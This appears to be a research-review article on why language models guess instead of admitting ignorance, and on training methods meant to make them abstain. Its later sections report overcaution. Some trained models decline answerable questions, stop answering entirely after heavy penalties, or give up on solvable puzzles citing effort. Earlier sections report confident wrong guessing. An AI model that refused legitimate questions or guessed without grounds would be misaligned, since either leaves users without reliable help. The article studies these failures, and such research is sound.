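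A response here also includes the reasoning, so a model might settle on one way of writing out a solution and still consider several diagnoses along the way. Evans found a wider range of hypotheses in reasoning models, which is the opposite of what we would expect from narrowing. Researchers could test this directly by giving a model the same patient cases before and after RLVR and counting the reasonable diagnoses it considers.

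### Other reasons why models guess

Guessing begins with pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this stage would produce false statements even if all the text were true. Their proof links writing true statements to the easier task of telling true statements from false ones:

err ≥ 2 × err_c − V/E − δ

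err is the share of the model's statements that are false. err_c is how often the model would misclassify statements from an equal mix of true and false ones, if a statement counted as "true" whenever the model gave it a high enough probability. V/E is the ratio of valid replies to false ones, and δ is a measure of poor calibration that pretraining tends to keep small.

A question about someone's birthday has two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates, so V/E is about 0.005. If the model misclassifies 10% of the statements and δ is close to zero, at least 19% of its statements will be false. Birthdays are hard because they follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

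This explains invented facts better than it explains answers to incomplete questions. A model that gives the wrong birthday never learned the right one, whereas a model that diagnoses a patient without a necessary blood test lacks information that the question didn't include. Still, pretraining helps explain why the models in these experiments guessed so often before RLVR.

Human preferences are another possible cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model trained to please them would then learn to sound sure. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, provide some support for this. They show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, before the term RLVR was in use,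 and its reinforcement learning relied largely on human feedback. But preference training made the Tulu 3 models decline to answer more often on most kinds of question, so it doesn't always have this effect.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after later training mostly because of the tests used to rank them. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit. A company that wants to top the rankings therefore has a reason to release a model that always guesses, whichever training method it uses.

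They prove that declining is never the best choice under such scoring, but they don't measure how much any company changed a model in response to that incentive. The rankings could also influence models through RLVR if companies choose training questions that resemble the tests, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

### What is known about commercial models

Researchers could test RLVR in open models because they could train the models themselves or download a copy from each stage of training. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep these copies private, so outsiders can test only the finished products. Gu and colleagues found that the open and commercial models they tested declined only 18.6% to 41.4% of incomplete questions. But a finished product has been through every stage of training, so its behaviour can't show which stage made it guess. *AbstentionBench* varied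 how much OpenAI's o1 reasoned before answering, and the results were mixed, unlike those for the open reasoning models.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows that a commercial reasoning model can decline to answer some questions. It compares two of the company's 2025 reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
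| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini would rank first by accuracy, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as OpenAI's newer model. The figures don't show what OpenAI changed in the newer model. Also, declining to answer a question about an obscure fact is a different skill from noticing that a patient's history is incomplete.

None of the before-and-after experiments tested whether RLVR makes a model stop gathering information too soon, because the models received all the information for each question at once. A company could test this by comparing copies of one model saved just before and just after RLVR. It could use a test such as OncoRounds, in which the model must request each result. If the later copy requested fewer useful results before giving a final diagnosis, that would be much stronger evidence that RLVR causes something like premature closure.

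## Can AI models be taught to hold back?

Open models, at least, can be taught to hold back. When training penalizes wrong answers and neither rewards nor penalizes declining, models decline more often and make far fewer errors. But they also withhold answers they would have got right, and a heavy penalty can make a model decline almost every question. Another approach has the model answer every question and rewards it for accurately stating how likely it is to be right. Giving models reminders like those devised for doctors has achieved much less than training them.

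### A penalty for wrong answers

The simplest remedy is to add a third outcome to the reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer.

In the earlier example, two of the eight replies to a question were right, five were wrong and one declined. Under ordinary RLVR, A was about −0.6 for declining, the same as for a wrong answer. With the penalty, the average reward is (2 − 5) / 8, or −0.375, so the reward of 0 for declining is now above average. A is about +1.6 for the right answers, +0.4 for declining and −0.7 for the wrong answers, so training makes declining more likely. If right answers had outnumbered wrong ones, the average would have been above 0 and training would have discouraged declining. With a penalty of λ, training encourages declining when the share of attempted answers that are right is below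 λ / (1 + λ) and discourages it when the share is above that, the same threshold as in an exam with penalties.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions, then tested it on a set of similar questions and three other question sets. The model received search results with each question. The table gives averages over the four sets.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
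| Trained with declining scored as wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Trained with the three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Per 100 questions, the model trained with the three-way reward gave about eight fewer correct answers and 29 fewer wrong ones than the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. On the hardest questions, which almost no version of the model could answer, it declined 84.5% of the time, while the other model got nearly all of them wrong.

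Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding or penalising models for declining to answer. On the questions most like the training set, a bonus of 0.5 raised the share declined from 24% to 34%, but correct answers fell from about 57% to 51%. A penalty of 0.5 raised wrong answers from 19% to 27%.

### How heavy should the penalty be?

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained separate copies of a model with different penalties. In one experiment, they trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on 25,600 short medical exam questions. They then tested the copies on longer questions from a US licensing exam, each describing a patient.

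| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Questions answered | Wrong, out of all questions | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 75.6% | 32.8% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 67% | 26.0% | 7.1% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 83% | 5.6% | 0.8% | 85.7% |

With a penalty of 10, the model declined more than 99% of the questions. That may have been the best it could do, because answering would have scored better than declining only if accuracy was above 91%, and none of the copies was that accurate.

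The copy trained with a penalty of 5 was very reliable when it answered, but it was hardly more useful than one that never answered. For every 100 questions, it got about 4.8 right and 0.8 wrong. With one mark for each right answer and five off for each error, it scored 0.8, compared with 0 for declining every question.

The trade-off was much better in mathematics. Without a penalty, a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, got 11.4% of difficult competition problems wrong and 88.5% right. With a penalty of 1, wrong answers fell to 6.3%, while correct answers fell only to 87.6%. With a penalty of 10, wrong answers fell to 2.8%, but correct answers fell to 62.9%.

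The difference seems to come from how well each model could identify the questions it would get wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues took the questions that the penalty-1 copies usually declined and gave them to the copies trained without a penalty. In mathematics, those copies got 34% of these questions right, compared with 88.5% overall. On the licensing exam, they got 36% right, compared with 52.5% overall. The medical model was therefore much worse at choosing when to hold back, but it was also smaller, so the subject may not fully explain the gap.

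A penalty can also make a model give up too early. In a third experiment, on logic puzzles, one copy trained with a penalty reasoned like the copy trained without one, but stopped a step short of the solution and replied "I don't know". Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 replies in which the model declined to answer, and 59% of those replies gave time or effort as the reason. The puzzles contained everything needed to solve them. A model that declines for lack of effort has stopped looking too soon, as has a model that guesses, though declining is the safer mistake.

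### Letting the user choose the standard

A fixed penalty for wrong answers suits only one purpose. Someone planning a quiz might accept answers that are 60% likely to be right, while a pharmacist might want 99%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model trained to follow a confidence target t written into the prompt. The penalty for a wrong answer is t / (1 − t), so a target of 0.9 means a penalty of 9, and answering improves the model's expected score only if the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

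In an earlier attempt at this, the model declined equally often whatever the target. He and colleagues trace the failure to the step in GRPO that divides each reward by the standard deviation of the group. Suppose half of a group's replies decline and half are wrong. After the division, the advantage A is +1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 9. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so the size of the penalty, which was supposed to convey the target, rarely affected training.

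They dropped the division. Because very large penalties could then dominate training, they also gradually scaled down all the rewards for high targets, which doesn't change the point at which answering is better rewarded than declining. With Qwen3-4B, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions declined from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests. Accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%. When it had to answer every question, the model was almost as accurate as one trained with ordinary RLVR (57.4% compared with 58.2%).

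The model still can't be relied on to meet the user's target, since its 81% accuracy is well short of 90%. A larger model came much closer when the researchers pooled all the questions, but not on obscure facts. On one set of obscure questions, its accuracy averaged 37 percentage points below the target, almost the same shortfall as for a model with no such training. It declined more of these questions than the ordinary model, but most of the answers it did give were wrong.

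Mohamadi and colleagues had also tried to train one model to handle several penalties. Changing the penalty in the prompt changed how often the model declined to answer by only eight percentage points, compared with 34 between separately trained copies. The division can't explain this result, because they had used a version of GRPO that already leaves it out. Unusually large penalties may have contributed to the problem.

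### When a model stops answering altogether

In the logic-puzzle experiment, the model trained with a penalty of 20 marks per error declined every puzzle, which scores 0. This was a failure of training, because the copy trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.56 marks per puzzle even under the 20-mark penalty.

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analyse how a model can get stuck declining to answer. If it declines 999 times out of 1,000, fewer than 1% of groups of eight replies will contain an answer. The model learns nothing from the other groups, because all their replies receive the same reward.

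Developers often add a safeguard to reinforcement learning, a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. Che and colleagues prove that this pull can fade along with the reward. If s is the probability that the model answers, both forces on its tendency to answer are multiplied by

s(1 − s)

This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in 1,000 attempts. The safeguard is therefore weakest when the model has almost stopped answering, which is when it is most needed. By then the average reward has risen from below zero to zero, so a developer watching the training curve would see an improvement.

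In their analysis, this collapse happens only if answering every training question would lose marks on average and the same part of the model decides whether to answer each one. Penalties on hard questions then make the model less willing to answer easy ones.

Che and colleagues produced the effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of easy and hard trivia questions. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the probability stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a larger model, the probability fell just as fast, stayed low for about 6,000 steps and then largely recovered.

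Heavy penalties don't always have this result. Che and colleagues suggest that Wei's model avoided it because answering the training questions probably scored better, on average, than declining them. That can't be true of the medical model. With a penalty of 2, answering scores better only if the model is right more than 67% of the time, and this one was right about 48% of the time before the penalties began. Yet it still answered a quarter of the licensing questions. This may be because it could reason before deciding, whereas Che's models had to choose between answering and declining at the start of the reply.

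### Rewarding honest confidence

Che and colleagues' solution is to make the model answer every question during training and state its confidence. Whoever uses the model can then ignore answers below a chosen level. Damani and colleagues had already trained models in this way. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between the stated confidence q and the outcome:

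R = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term reaches its minimum of zero when q equals p, so the model earns its highest expected reward, p², by stating its true chance of being right.

| Chance of being right | Reward with honest confidence | Reward when claiming 100% |
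|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.60 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.80 |

As in certainty-based marking, a model never gains by declining to answer. "I don't know" scores at most 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average if the model reports 10% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on the same incomplete sets of paragraphs they had used for ordinary RLVR. On similar questions, the model's accuracy was 62.1%, almost as high as after RLVR, and its calibration error was only 0.03. On unrelated questions, its accuracy was 56.2%, slightly higher than after RLVR, and its calibration error was less than half as large, though still high at 0.21. When the model gave several contradictory answers to one of these unrelated questions, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

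He and colleagues trained their own model with this reward and found that its confidence scores came only in steps of ten percentage points, so a user who wanted answers at least 95% likely to be right could not separate them from answers rated at 90%.

The p² formula also gives the model less incentive to get better at hard questions. Raising the chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under ordinary RLVR, each improvement adds 0.10. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight. If it counts double, the expected reward is p + p², and the same improvements add 0.13 and 0.27.

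Ma and colleagues did find a loss of accuracy on a hard mathematics competition when they used Damani's reward, though they explain it differently. They argue that in an overconfident model, changes that make answers more accurate tend to raise confidence too, while better calibration requires lower confidence, so the two goals conflict. Their own method rewards the words of the solution only for correctness and the words that state the confidence only for calibration. It matched the accuracy of ordinary RLVR on five mathematics tests and reduced calibration error from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

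The loss in accuracy may depend on the model. In He and colleagues' comparison on the same competition, Damani's reward lowered a small model's accuracy from 20.8% to 16.3%, but a larger model's only from 26.9% to 26.3%.

### The price of too much caution

A model that declines everything never gives a wrong answer, so a fair test must also include questions it should answer. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, built such a test from the online encyclopaedia for the video game Minecraft. They gave models pages written up to March 2025 and asked 700 questions answerable from those pages. Another 300 questions were about things documented only later, such as how much protection copper horse armour provides. For these, the model had to say it lacked the information. Saying that copper horse armour does not exist counted as a failure, because the pages could not establish that.

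One small model, Qwen2.5-3B, declined 35.7% of the unanswerable questions. Trust-Align 3B, a version that other researchers had trained to abstain, declined 89.3% of them but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

How much that matters depends on how often people ask unanswerable questions. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 questions are unanswerable. At these rates, Trust-Align would decline about 89 of them and about 508 of the other 900, so 85% of the questions it declined would be ones it could have answered. The real share would be slightly lower, because the search system failed to find the right passage for about 9% of the answerable questions, and declining some of those would be sensible.

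Thakur and colleagues tested three models trained to abstain. All three answered less often, but they did about as well as the best ordinary models that answered at the same rate, so the training had not made them clearly better at choosing when to decline. Among the 27 models tested, neither larger nor newer ones were significantly better at acknowledging what information they lacked.

The way a model learns to decline also affects how often it declines questions in other subjects. Wei and colleagues compared their three-way reward with a method that trains a model to imitate the reply "I don't know" on questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. After training on factual questions, the imitating model declined 91% of a set of school mathematics problems, most of which it could solve before. The model trained with the three-way reward declined 3% and solved slightly more of the problems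 than before.

### Reminders, panels and new information

Microsoft's 2025 diagnostic system copies medicine more directly by having a language model play a panel of doctors, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who runs through a checklist. The panel can also ask questions and order tests, so a better diagnosis might come from the new findings rather than from the challenge. To isolate the challenger's effect, researchers would have to test the same model with and without that role, giving it the same findings and the same number of attempts each time.

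Several experiments test the effect of a reminder separately from other changes. Damani and colleagues tested models with and without an instruction to analyse their uncertainty before stating their confidence. The table gives the calibration error (lower is better).

| | Similar questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary RLVR, told to analyse uncertainty | 0.34 | 0.39 |
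| Trained with the confidence reward, no analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Trained with the confidence reward, with analysis | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The instruction helped a little in every case, but the training helped far more.

Telling a model about a penalty for wrong answers sometimes has no effect. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 1,273 medical exam questions with "I don't know" as an extra option, and told them that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. No model ever chose that option, although they got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. Handler's cautionary prompt worked better, perhaps because it told models when to abstain instead of leaving them to work it out from a penalty.

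In another method, a model predicts whether its answer will succeed, much as a doctor in a diagnostic time-out stops to question the diagnosis. *Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used these predictions during training and gave double weight to attempts whose outcome the model had predicted wrongly. By the end of training on science questions, 24% of the answers the model predicted would be right were wrong, compared with 34% after ordinary training. But giving extra weight to all failures, predicted or not, lowered the figure almost as much, to 25%. The predictions helped more in a test of using software tools, where the figure was 34% with them, 41% after ordinary training and 39% with extra weight on all failures.

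A panel made of copies of one model can still correct careless mistakes. When Mohamadi and colleagues had a model solve each competition problem 16 times and took the most common answer, errors fell from 11.4% to 8.9%. They also tried passing each problem from the most cautious copy to progressively bolder ones until one answered. They compared this to a doctor consulting a specialist, but a specialist knows more than the referring doctor, while the next copy was mainly more likely to answer. Adding the boldest copy at the end of the chain produced answers to another 4.5% of the problems, and about two-thirds of those answers were wrong.

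New information has a larger effect, but it can also mislead. In the Minecraft test, models given no passages correctly declined an average of 17% of the unanswerable questions. With five relevant passages, they declined 56%, and their accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 24% to 69%. Thakur and colleagues then let the models request up to two more rounds of passages if they judged the first five insufficient. Accuracy barely changed, but correct refusals fell to 46%. For example, GPT-OSS 120B rightly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after searching further, it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.
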